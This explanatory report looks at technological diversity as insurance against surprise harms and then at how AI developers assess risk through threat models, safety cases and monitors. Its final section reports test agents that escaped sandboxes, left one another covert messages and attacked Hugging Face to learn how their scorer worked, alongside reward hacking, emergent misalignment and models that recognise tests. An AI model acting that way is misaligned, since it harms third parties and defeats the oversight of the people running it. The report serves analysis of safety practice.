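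The reply is weakest when the existing technology also does lasting damage, as with refrigerants. HFC-134a, which many cooling systems still contain, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Some newer gases, the hydrofluoroolefins, warm it far less, but several of them break down partly or wholly into trifluoroacetic acid, a PFAS that hardly degrades. White & Case reports that the risk committee included fluorinated gases in its proposed ban, while recognising that they generally have low toxicity and that some affect the climate less. A regulator who rejects the newer gases may prolong the warming, but approving them adds more trifluoroacetic acid to the environment. The regulator can't decide between them by persistence, though it is a good reason to consider propane, which avoids both problems. Propane catches fire easily, but engineers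 can at least identify that danger and estimate how often fires will occur.

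## Technological diversity as insurance against surprise

A government can allow several ways of cooling homes. If some households use the new gas, some propane and some shade, an unforeseen harm from the gas can come only from the homes that use it. In 2001 the European Environment Agency's editors argued that such diversity provides "insurance" against surprises like mesothelioma and ozone loss. They reasoned that a surprise will be smaller if several technologies compete to meet a need than if one has a near monopoly worldwide, as asbestos, PCBs and halocarbons (the family of gases that includes CFCs) once did.

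Advocates of technological diversity argue that it limits the size of each surprise, not the number of surprises. A country with four refrigerants has four chances of picking one with a hidden fault, and it has to pay for four supply chains. Whether diversity is worthwhile depends largely on how fast harm grows with a technology's market share and how different the technologies really are.

### Variety, balance and disparity

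Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, breaks diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of options, balance is how evenly they share the market, and disparity is how much they differ from one another. He considers an equal mix of lignite, brown coal, oil and gas less diverse than an equal mix of coal, nuclear and renewable energy, although it has four entries instead of three. (Lignite and brown coal are usually two names for the same fuel, which makes his point even better.)

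He combines the three properties in an index:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ^α × (pᵢpⱼ)^β

The sum covers each pair of options once. Each p is an option's share of the market, d is a score for disparity, or how different the two options are, and the exponents α and β set how much disparity and balance count. If both exponents are 1, you multiply the two shares and the disparity for each pair, then add up the results. If both are 0, the index counts the pairs.

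Suppose three similar fluorinated gases each differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one has 80% of the market while the other two have 10% each. The index is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.034. Equal shares would nearly double it. Keeping the shares equal but replacing two of the gases with propane and shade, so that every pair differs by 0.8, would then quadruple it.

| Market shares | Disparity of each pair | Index |
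|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.034 |
| One third each | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| One third each | 0.8 | 0.267 |

The index behaves oddly when some pairs of options differ more than others. One of Stirling's requirements was that equal shares should give the highest value for a given set of options, but Rousseau (2018), in *The repeat rate*, pointed out that the index doesn't meet it. Suppose two fluorinated gases differ from each other by 0.1 and from propane by 1. Equal shares give 0.233, but the index rises to 0.256 if propane has half the market and each gas has a quarter. This is defensible, since two nearly identical gases should count as little more than one option. It is harder to defend what happens when the second gas is introduced. Propane and one gas with half the market each score 0.25, so adding the other gas and equalising the shares lowers the index to 0.233. *Rethinking Ecological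 Measures Of Functional Diversity* (2025) found a similar problem in ecology, where almost all the measures it examined break the rule that adding a novel species should increase diversity.

These faults are a good reason not to make the index an official target. Stirling offers it only as a way to explore the implications of different judgements about the options, and it works well enough for that.

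Ignorance causes a deeper problem, because nobody can know in advance which differences will matter. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Farmers were growing many different hybrids, but roughly 85% of the maize had the same type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Seed companies liked this type because it made the plants' pollen sterile, which saved the cost of removing tassels by hand. It also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. An official who had counted hybrids in 1969 would have found plenty of diversity. Researchers in the Philippines had reported the weakness in 1961, so someone could have scored the right difference, but the American seed industry hadn't acted on it. (The extra planting of 1971, one of the four genuine false alarms, was a response to this epidemic.)

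### When splitting the market reduces harm

A simple model shows how diversity works as insurance. Suppose n technologies share a market equally and each independently has a probability q of a hidden hazard. If a hazardous technology has the whole market, the harm is 100. The table compares one technology with four when q is 0.1.

| | One technology | Four technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one surprise | 10% | 34% |
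| Expected harm, if proportional to market share | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of that harm | 30 | 15 |
| Expected harm, if it grows with the square of the share | 10 | 2.5 |
| Expected cost, if every hazard costs 4 whatever its share | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If four technologies with equal market shares each have an independent 10% chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, compared with 10% for a single technology. Diversity therefore makes surprises more frequent. If harm is proportional to market share, each surprise does 25 units of damage instead of 100, but there are four times as many on average. For n technologies, each with probability q of a surprise, the expected harm is n × q × 100/n, or 100q, which doesn't depend on n. Diversity reduces only the spread of possible harm, but this still matters to a society that could recover from a loss of 25 but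 not from a loss of 100.

If harm grows with the square of the share, the expected harm is n × q × 100/n², or 100q/n, so it falls as the number of technologies rises. Harm may grow this way because a more widely used technology takes longer to replace. Suppose the new refrigerant turns out to be harmful, and manufacturers can replace 500,000 units a year. If all five million homes have it, replacement takes ten years, and the units run for a further 25 million unit-years. If a quarter of the homes have it, replacement takes two and a half years and the total is about 1.6 million unit-years, a sixteenth as much. Harm can also have a threshold. If the acid reaches three times the level that harms water plants when every home uses the gas, it stays below that level when only a quarter do.

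CFCs fit this pattern. The main reaction cycle in the ozone hole begins when two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, so halving the chlorine cuts the cycle's rate to about a quarter. Asbestos fits less well, because assessors usually treat the lung cancer risk as proportional to the amount of fibre a worker inhales. When risk is proportional to exposure, splitting the market among several materials lowers the expected harm only if the alternatives are safer on average. Most of them probably were, but a builder choosing insulation in 1900 couldn't have been sure.

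Some costs don't depend on market share. Each new hazard needs an investigation, new rules and perhaps a court case, even if few people use the product, so these costs rise with n. If each hazard has a fixed cost of 4 and causes other harm equal to 100 times the square of the technology's market share, the expected total is 100q/n + 4nq, which is lowest with five technologies. This result doesn't depend on q, which nobody knows under ignorance, but someone still has to guess how large the other harm is relative to the fixed cost.

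The model also assumes that the hazards are independent. Suppose each technology has a 5% chance of a hazard of its own, and there is another 5% chance of a hazard that all four share. The expected harm under the square rule is then about 6 instead of 2.5, because a shared hazard affects the whole market at once. Shared hazards are a realistic worry because manufacturers often replace a product with a similar one. The European Environment Agency's editors note that the earliest substitutes for asbestos were fibrous minerals with some of the same dangerous properties, including fibre size, although their risks proved much lower. Four brands of air conditioner that all leak the same acid would provide almost no insurance, and the same is true of four products built on the same AI model.

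### How one technology takes the whole market

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people use it. W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s that this can lead one technology to take the whole market. Suppose two refrigerants are equally good, but half of all buyers would pay €60 more for one and the other half would pay €60 more for its rival. Every 10,000 extra units in use make a refrigerant €1 cheaper to own, because more engineers know how to service it and more shops stock the parts. Once one refrigerant is more than 600,000 units ahead, even buyers who prefer its rival will choose it, and its lead then grows with every sale. A chance run of early customers can start this process, or a firm selling at a loss until it is ahead.

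In his 2010 article, Stirling gave the QWERTY keyboard, VHS video tape and the light-water nuclear reactor as examples of lock-in, and argued that they show how a dominant technology crowds out alternatives. He had been more cautious in *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity* (1998), where he conceded that none of the standard examples is conclusive, because it is hard to know how well the abandoned technology would have done. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had criticised the evidence that QWERTY is slower than its rivals, and early VHS tapes had the advantage of recording for longer.

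Their criticism is a good one if the question is whether markets choose badly, but it matters less for surprises. A technology can win on merit and still expose everyone to the same hidden fault, as CFCs did.

Markets may also supply too little diversity because the people who pay for it get almost none of the benefit. Suppose a propane unit costs a household €20 more than a unit with the dominant gas but reduces the expected damage to the country by €30. The country would gain €10 overall, but the household's share of the €30 is far less than a cent, so it buys the cheaper unit. Seed companies were in much the same position in the 1960s. Each saved labour by using the common cytoplasm, and farmers across the country bore most of the loss when the fungus arrived.

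Firms protect themselves against some surprises, for example by keeping two suppliers in case one fails. They have less reason to guard against harm to strangers, especially if they won't have to pay for it. The European Environment Agency's editors found that the prices of asbestos, halocarbons and PCBs left out the damage to health and the environment, which kept technically superior substitutes off the market for too long. They recommended taxes and liability rules to correct such prices. But a government can't set a tax rate for a harm that nobody has identified. If it wants diversity as protection against ignorance, it has to pay for it more directly, for instance by reserving part of its own purchases for minority technologies. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, whom Stirling quotes, wanted governments to fund a deliberately diversified range of research instead of championing a single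 technology such as nuclear power.

### What the insurance costs

Diversifying means using some options that looked worse than the favourite, and the history of refrigerators shows how much harm this can do. If a government had kept half the market on the older, poisonous gases in the 1930s, it would have reduced the damage to the ozone layer, but it would have accepted a steady number of foreseeable deaths to guard against a harm that nobody could describe. Few people would have thought this reasonable at the time, and they would not obviously have been wrong.

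Stirling readily accepts that diversity is rarely a "free lunch". His list of costs includes lost economies of scale, lost standardisation, weaker accountability and the expense of dealing with more suppliers. He proposes adding the value of diversity to the performance of the individual options and seeing which mix comes out best. Suppose the new gas scores 10 for performance and propane scores 8, and the two differ by 1. If the gas has a share p of the market, the total value is

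10p + 8(1 − p) + δp(1 − p),

where δ is the value the decision-maker puts on diversity. At a δ of 2 or less, the best choice is to use only the new gas. At 4 the gas should have 75% of the market, and at 20 it should have 55%. Stirling worked through a much larger version with 29 ways of generating electricity in Britain, though with illustrative scores, so it demonstrates the method and not the right mix for Britain.

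A low δ can mean that the person choosing it trusts the performance scores, and a high δ that she expects surprises, but she has no data from which to calculate it. The earlier model has the same problem with q once diversity has an upfront cost. If each technology also costs 0.6 to maintain, whether or not it proves hazardous, three technologies are best when q is 0.1, but one is best when q is 0.01. A regulator who thinks hidden hazards are very rare should therefore accept a monopoly, and nobody can show that she is wrong until a surprise occurs.

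More technologies also give the regulator more to test. Suppose she can afford a thorough study of one refrigerant, which would halve its chance of a hidden hazard from 0.1 to 0.05, but spreading the money over four would barely lower the chance for any of them. If harm is proportional to market share, expected harm is 5 with the single tested gas and 10 with the four. If harm grows with the square of the share, the four gases have the lower expected harm, at 2.5 compared with 5, despite the less effective testing.

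Small markets can also delay detection. A health agency that needs 900,000 person-years to notice a doubling of a rare disease will get them in three years from 300,000 users, but in twelve years from 75,000. But people who use a different technology provide a comparison group. Doctors couldn't have linked DES to cancer as they did if every pregnant woman had taken it.

### Evidence from electricity

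Researchers have tried hardest to measure this insurance in the field of electricity. In a study published in January 2025, Daniel Navia and Laura Diaz Anadon of Cambridge University modelled how far gas prices drive electricity prices in Europe. They estimated that each €1 rise in the price of gas raises the annual electricity price by €1.40, and that this effect would fall to €1 if countries met their 2030 renewable energy targets and to below €0.50 if they went well beyond them. But wind and solar power may cut prices so far that investors stop building more, according to the University of Cambridge's *Electricity prices across Europe to stabilise if 2030 targets for renewable energy*. Navia suggested that governments might have to redesign energy markets to keep the insurance, which supports the view that markets alone won't supply enough of it.

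Two reports from 2026 examine savings that have already occurred. Euronews (2026) reported a study by the campaign group Positive Money, which found that renewable energy had cut electricity prices by an average of 24.2% in 19 European countries between 2023 and 2025. Ember, an energy think tank, calculated the €10 saving in *Renewables shield Spanish power bills by €10 a month* (2026) for a period when gas prices were spiking. Both organisations favour renewable energy, though their findings are in the same direction as the Cambridge model's.

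All three studies concern the price of gas, a hazard familiar to every energy ministry. They show that a different energy mix can protect people under strict uncertainty, but they don't test protection against ignorance. The savings also come from burning less gas, not from diversity itself. A country that relied entirely on wind would also be immune to gas prices, even though its lack of diversity would leave it badly exposed to calm weather.

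The French nuclear industry is a better test. Nuclear power stations supply about 70% of France's electricity, and the utility EDF built them to a few standard designs to save money. In late 2021 inspectors found cracks in the pipes of an emergency cooling system, caused by a kind of corrosion that EDF hadn't expected there. EDF shut down other reactors to check them. These shutdowns and delayed maintenance contributed to a 23% fall in nuclear output in 2022, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years. Standardisation made the disruption larger, although it also helped inspectors work out which other reactors to check. Neighbouring countries, which generated their electricity in different ways, provided the insurance by exporting to France.

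A varied grid can still fail because of how its parts interact. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage disconnected one power plant after another and blacked out Spain and Portugal, the first blackout of its kind on Europe's main grid. Spain had a wide mix of generators, but under the rules at the time most wind and solar plants couldn't actively help control the voltage. Ember reports that new regulation will let them help stabilise the grid. Engineers who test each technology separately can miss such faults, and the number of pairs to test grows from six with four technologies to 45 with ten.

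## How AI risk assessment relies on threat models, and what that leaves out

The companies that build the most capable AI models also look for dangers one at a time. They start from threat models, each of which describes a path from an AI capability to a specific harm, and test whether a new model has that capability. Twelve developers have published safety policies that take this approach, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

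### From a named harm to a release decision

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses threat models to describe two ways that chemical or biological weapons could cause catastrophic damage. In the first, people with ordinary technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, want to make and release a known kind of weapon but lack the skill. In the second, a well-funded team wants to design a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 but can't recruit one of the few hundred specialists who know how. In both cases, an AI model might supply the missing expertise.

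Anthropic then sets a capability threshold on each path. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with ordinary training, and the second if it can replace the scarce specialist. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High level for models that help novices make known biological threats and a Critical level for models that help experts create new ones.

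Developers then test their models. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't then rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them without having established that they were needed. The late-lessons editors would have called this precautionary prevention, since the company acted on an identified harm whose probability it couldn't estimate.

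The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, checks on customers who need an exemption, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. Anthropic also guards against theft of the model, because a thief could remove the filters.

Finally, developers judge the risk that remains. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the remaining risk from each threat and whether the benefits justify it. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. Google's managers can also conclude that releasing their model adds little risk if a rival has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.

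### Three companies, three lists

| Developer | Dangers with a threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; new types; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |

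Google sets a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to the company's other policies. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. The companies may disagree about which harms are serious enough to include, so these differences don't prove that any of them overlooked a harm.

OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It studies some other dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, as "research categories" until they meet these criteria. The criteria are sensible for setting thresholds, since a company can't set one for something it can't measure, but they exclude ignorance by design. In 1972, for example, ozone loss from CFCs would not have counted as plausible or measurable.

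The lists change over time. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, because it had decided that the levels of this ability it first had in mind weren't dangerous enough. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite, the company said its models were little more than chat programs when it wrote the first version in 2023. They have since learned to browse the web, run code and act over many steps, and each ability brought new risks.

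### AI in the four states

Few of the serious dangers from AI count as risk in the strict sense. If a filter lets through 20 of 10,000 attacks of a familiar kind, an assessor can soundly estimate that the next such attack has a 0.2% chance of success. But attackers will look for methods that work better, as Anthropic acknowledges when it declines to guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers". The overall success rate of future attacks is therefore indeterminate in Wynne's sense.

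The biological threat is a case of strict uncertainty. Suppose that between one person a decade and ten people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and that each has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of success without AI. If a model multiplies this chance by 2.5, it would add between 0.00015 and 0.15 successful attacks a year, a thousandfold range. Better tests of the model would reduce uncertainty only about the multiplier. Bayesians would dispute the term "strict uncertainty" because they would still assign a probability to an attack.

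Loss of human control over AI is harder to classify. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun doubt that the current kind of AI could cause it, while other researchers consider it a serious possibility of unknown probability. The list includes it if an entry can be as broad as "people lose control of an AI system", but if each entry has to name the mechanism, many of the ways it could happen are probably missing. As with Three Mile Island, whether it counts as uncertainty or ignorance depends on how closely a listed event has to match the real one.

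Other disputes are about what should count, so they belong under ambiguity. A message that one person calls manipulation may be legitimate campaigning to another, and Google describes its threshold for manipulation as exploratory. Anthropic's threshold for automated research raises a similar problem. The company considers it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, it decided in July 2026 that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Someone worried about dependence on AI for research could reasonably have decided the opposite.

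People also disagree about when a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly one that can do most of what people can do. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine definitions in *Levels of AGI* (2023). A rule that applies only to AGI would take effect at a different time under each definition, and a regulator couldn't choose between them by doing more testing.

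Ignorance can be illustrated only with effects that someone has since discovered. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the model gave hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. A survey of experts before publication found that the result was highly unexpected. The effect, called emergent misalignment, is now known, and assessors can test for it.

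### What the European code adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

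The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both systemic risks under the Act and catastrophic risks under Californian law. European rules thus brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk assessment a year after the company moved persuasion out of its own framework.

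Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. They have to list what could go wrong, drawing on sources such as research, incident reports and what they know about similar models, and decide which of these risks are systemic. They must also run open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. This goes further than the Commission's 2000 communication on precaution, which covered only identified dangers. But the duty is only to search, so a developer that searches carefully and finds nothing has complied even if it missed a risk.

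The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses the limits of testing more openly. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait for evidence may leave people unprotected. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma of control. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", because tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up until after release. Most of the evidence gaps in the report concern dangers it has already named. However, it also recommends using several layers of protection and making society better able to absorb shocks, which would also help against harms it doesn't list.

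### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for releasing a model might claim that the release won't make a biological attack significantly more likely. Three narrower claims would support this: the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, thieves can't get the model, and staff would notice if someone found a way round the filters. Each would come with evidence, so a critic could say exactly which step of the argument she rejected. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so every safety case includes a judgement about what risks people should accept.

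On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Several senior managers would review each document, and any one manager could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alarm in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep records the AI can't alter and track whether models recognise that they are in a test.

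The main advance in OpenAI's proposal is that it would apply while the model is still learning. Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse for release to outsiders but not for further development. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today". The proposal covered only reinforcement learning, not later use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containment, monitoring and other safeguards from research to public release.

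Several of these measures work without a named harm. A sealed test environment limits what a model can reach whatever it is trying to do, and a pause works whatever set off the alarm, but something must first trigger that alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Because the monitors look for broad categories of behaviour, they could catch a new kind of theft, but they might miss a harmful act that looks like ordinary work.

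OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it may struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation. Aviation safety cases have failed too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, whose safety case was about a year old, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved, and had badly underestimated the one in the part of the aircraft where the fire started.

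### Reading a passed test as safety

Google derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. A model that reaches none of them is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because Google reasons that it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to those scenarios. The tests therefore can't support a conclusion about paths that nobody foresaw. Google says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk, reviews the framework at least once a year and handles lesser harms under other policies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

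An assessor can still learn something about unlisted harms from a model passing the listed tests. Suppose half of new models are weak, always pass, and have a 1% chance of causing some severe unlisted harm. The other half are strong, pass 20% of the time, and have a 10% chance of causing it. Before testing, the average chance of the unlisted harm is 5.5%. Among models that pass, it is 2.5%, because most of them are weak.

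The inference fails once safeguards allow strong models to pass. If a company adds a filter for biological weapons and every model then passes, the chance of the unlisted harm returns to 5.5%, because the filter doesn't reduce that harm. A pass was therefore more reassuring when models were too weak to be dangerous than it is now. It is also becoming harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

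### Testing the list itself

Outsiders can check a list of threats even if it is incomplete. If a company says that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, someone can run a trial that could prove it wrong. No trial could disprove a general promise to be careful. Anthropic must also explain in its Risk Reports how it chose which threats to assess, so critics can challenge what it left out. Its rules for outside reviewers are weaker on this point. They require a review when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, requests one. Reviewers in the full process must say whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks", but the rules don't ask them to look for missing ones.

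Comparing two teams' lists of hazards can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose one team lists ten hazards and another lists eight, with six in common, making 12 in all. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If its eight are also 60% of all hazards, the total is about 13, so both teams have probably missed one. Software engineers use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain in a program. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. AI developers read one another's frameworks, and everyone tends to miss the same obscure hazards, so the estimate would probably be too low. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A shared list could raise the standard of the weakest company, but it could also spread one team's omissions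 to all of them.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues tried to make the search more systematic in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), using methods adapted from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors work through a classification of what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and for each entry trace the ways it might lead to harm. This makes gaps easier to see, but only if they fall within the classification.

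Simon Mylius took a different approach in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). In STPA, an analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, then asks how each control action could do harm by being absent, wrong, badly timed, or too short or long. For an emergency pause, the analyst would ask what happens if staff never order it, order it for the wrong run, order it an hour late or lift it too soon. Mylius applied the method to a published safety case for controlling an AI system and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. This single application doesn't show how much the method itself would overlook.

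### Limits on general ability

A threshold can also apply to a model's overall power instead of its role in a particular threat. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of its capabilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a more ambitious proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to set limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Society could raise these limits as safety methods improve, and a company whose model was about to pass one would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

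OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model with a perplexity of 8 is about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Basing limits on perplexity is like regulating a chemical for its persistence, because officials can measure either property without knowing what harm might follow.

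But perplexity is a much cruder measure than a half-life. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. A general limit would also have missed emergent misalignment, because the flawed code changed how GPT-4o behaved without making it more capable. And it would restrict powerful models that turned out to be harmless. Such limits are most justified for harms that only a very capable system could cause, which are probably also the hardest to reverse.

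### Looking without a list

Testers can also explore a model without deciding beforehand what they expect to find. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune had one AI model invent tasks for another and judge the results. It produced thousands of tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of abilities and types of failure. People who checked the AI's scores mostly agreed with them. The method is cheap and tests a wide range of abilities, but a model that invents tasks may overlook the same things as the model it is testing, especially if both learned from similar text.

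In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth could only put questions to the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. This is good evidence that open-ended testing can find a fault that isn't on the investigators' list, and that outside testers need more access than ordinary customers have. But the researchers had planted the fault, so they knew there was something to find and could check the teams' answers. Investigators of a real model don't know when to stop. The limit that Li, Hays and colleagues derived for the chance of a new kind of failure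 helps with that decision, but it doesn't measure how bad the failure would be.

Some harms won't appear in laboratory tests because they depend on millions of people using a system for years. Developers are better placed to notice these harms than the makers of CFCs were, since many keep records of how people use their products. Google says it learns from monitoring after release, but it mentions only incidents related to the risk areas on its list. To notice anything else, it would need something like the anglers' count of midges. For example, it could regularly survey the same users about their health, work and relationships, starting before a new model came out. Many users would object to a company collecting this information, so an independent body might have to run the survey.

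## Which of the AI incidents of 2026 were surprises

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute found that models they were testing for hacking skill had attacked real organisations, although nobody had told them to. The testers later published dates, and in some cases what their staff knew at the time, so outsiders can check whether anyone had described the behaviour beforehand and whether the people running the tests knew about it. Some of the trouble came from misconfiguration, such as a test machine left connected to the internet. This isn't ignorance in the strict sense, because such mistakes are well known and a routine check would have found this one.

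### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other people. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps) must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret code as proof. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on customers' models. It kept the agents in sandboxes (sealed test environments) and let them download software only from an internal store.

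The METR report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had used the store to leave one another messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents used login details that people had left exposed online and obtained private code and data.

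OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues interpret the motive differently. The agents could already produce the secret code for any task, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the agents' codes would have passed.

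METR's interpretation is well supported, because its investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning as well as the messages. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they left much of the analysis to AI models that they describe as often unreliable. If they are right, a tester who had listed the threat as "agents may steal the answers" and guarded the answers would have protected the wrong thing.

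OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows how much warning the company had:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the store and fails | No action reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in the store | No action reported |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI notices messages and forbidden internet access | No action reported |
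| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the messages and to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the store crashes, staff find that agents have taken control of it | Takes the store offline, closes some gaps and resumes tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again | Detects nothing until 19 July |

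This general kind of cheating was not a surprise. Researchers call it reward hacking, and OpenAI published work on it a decade ago. In 2024, the company's system card for its o1 model described how a model, given a hacking test that had failed to start properly, got the answer through a misconfigured part of the test system. The security researcher Bruce Schneier warned in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI systems would reach their goals in ways nobody intended, like a genie that grants a wish to the letter. His *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls the new cases "genie behavior".

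OpenAI could also have predicted which tasks would cause trouble. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators say that some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The sandbox escape belongs with the known and neglected harms, since staff had seen both the messages and the unauthorised access before July. Part of the failure was institutional ignorance. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't grasp the significance of the messages in early July. It accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings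 and failed to act on them.

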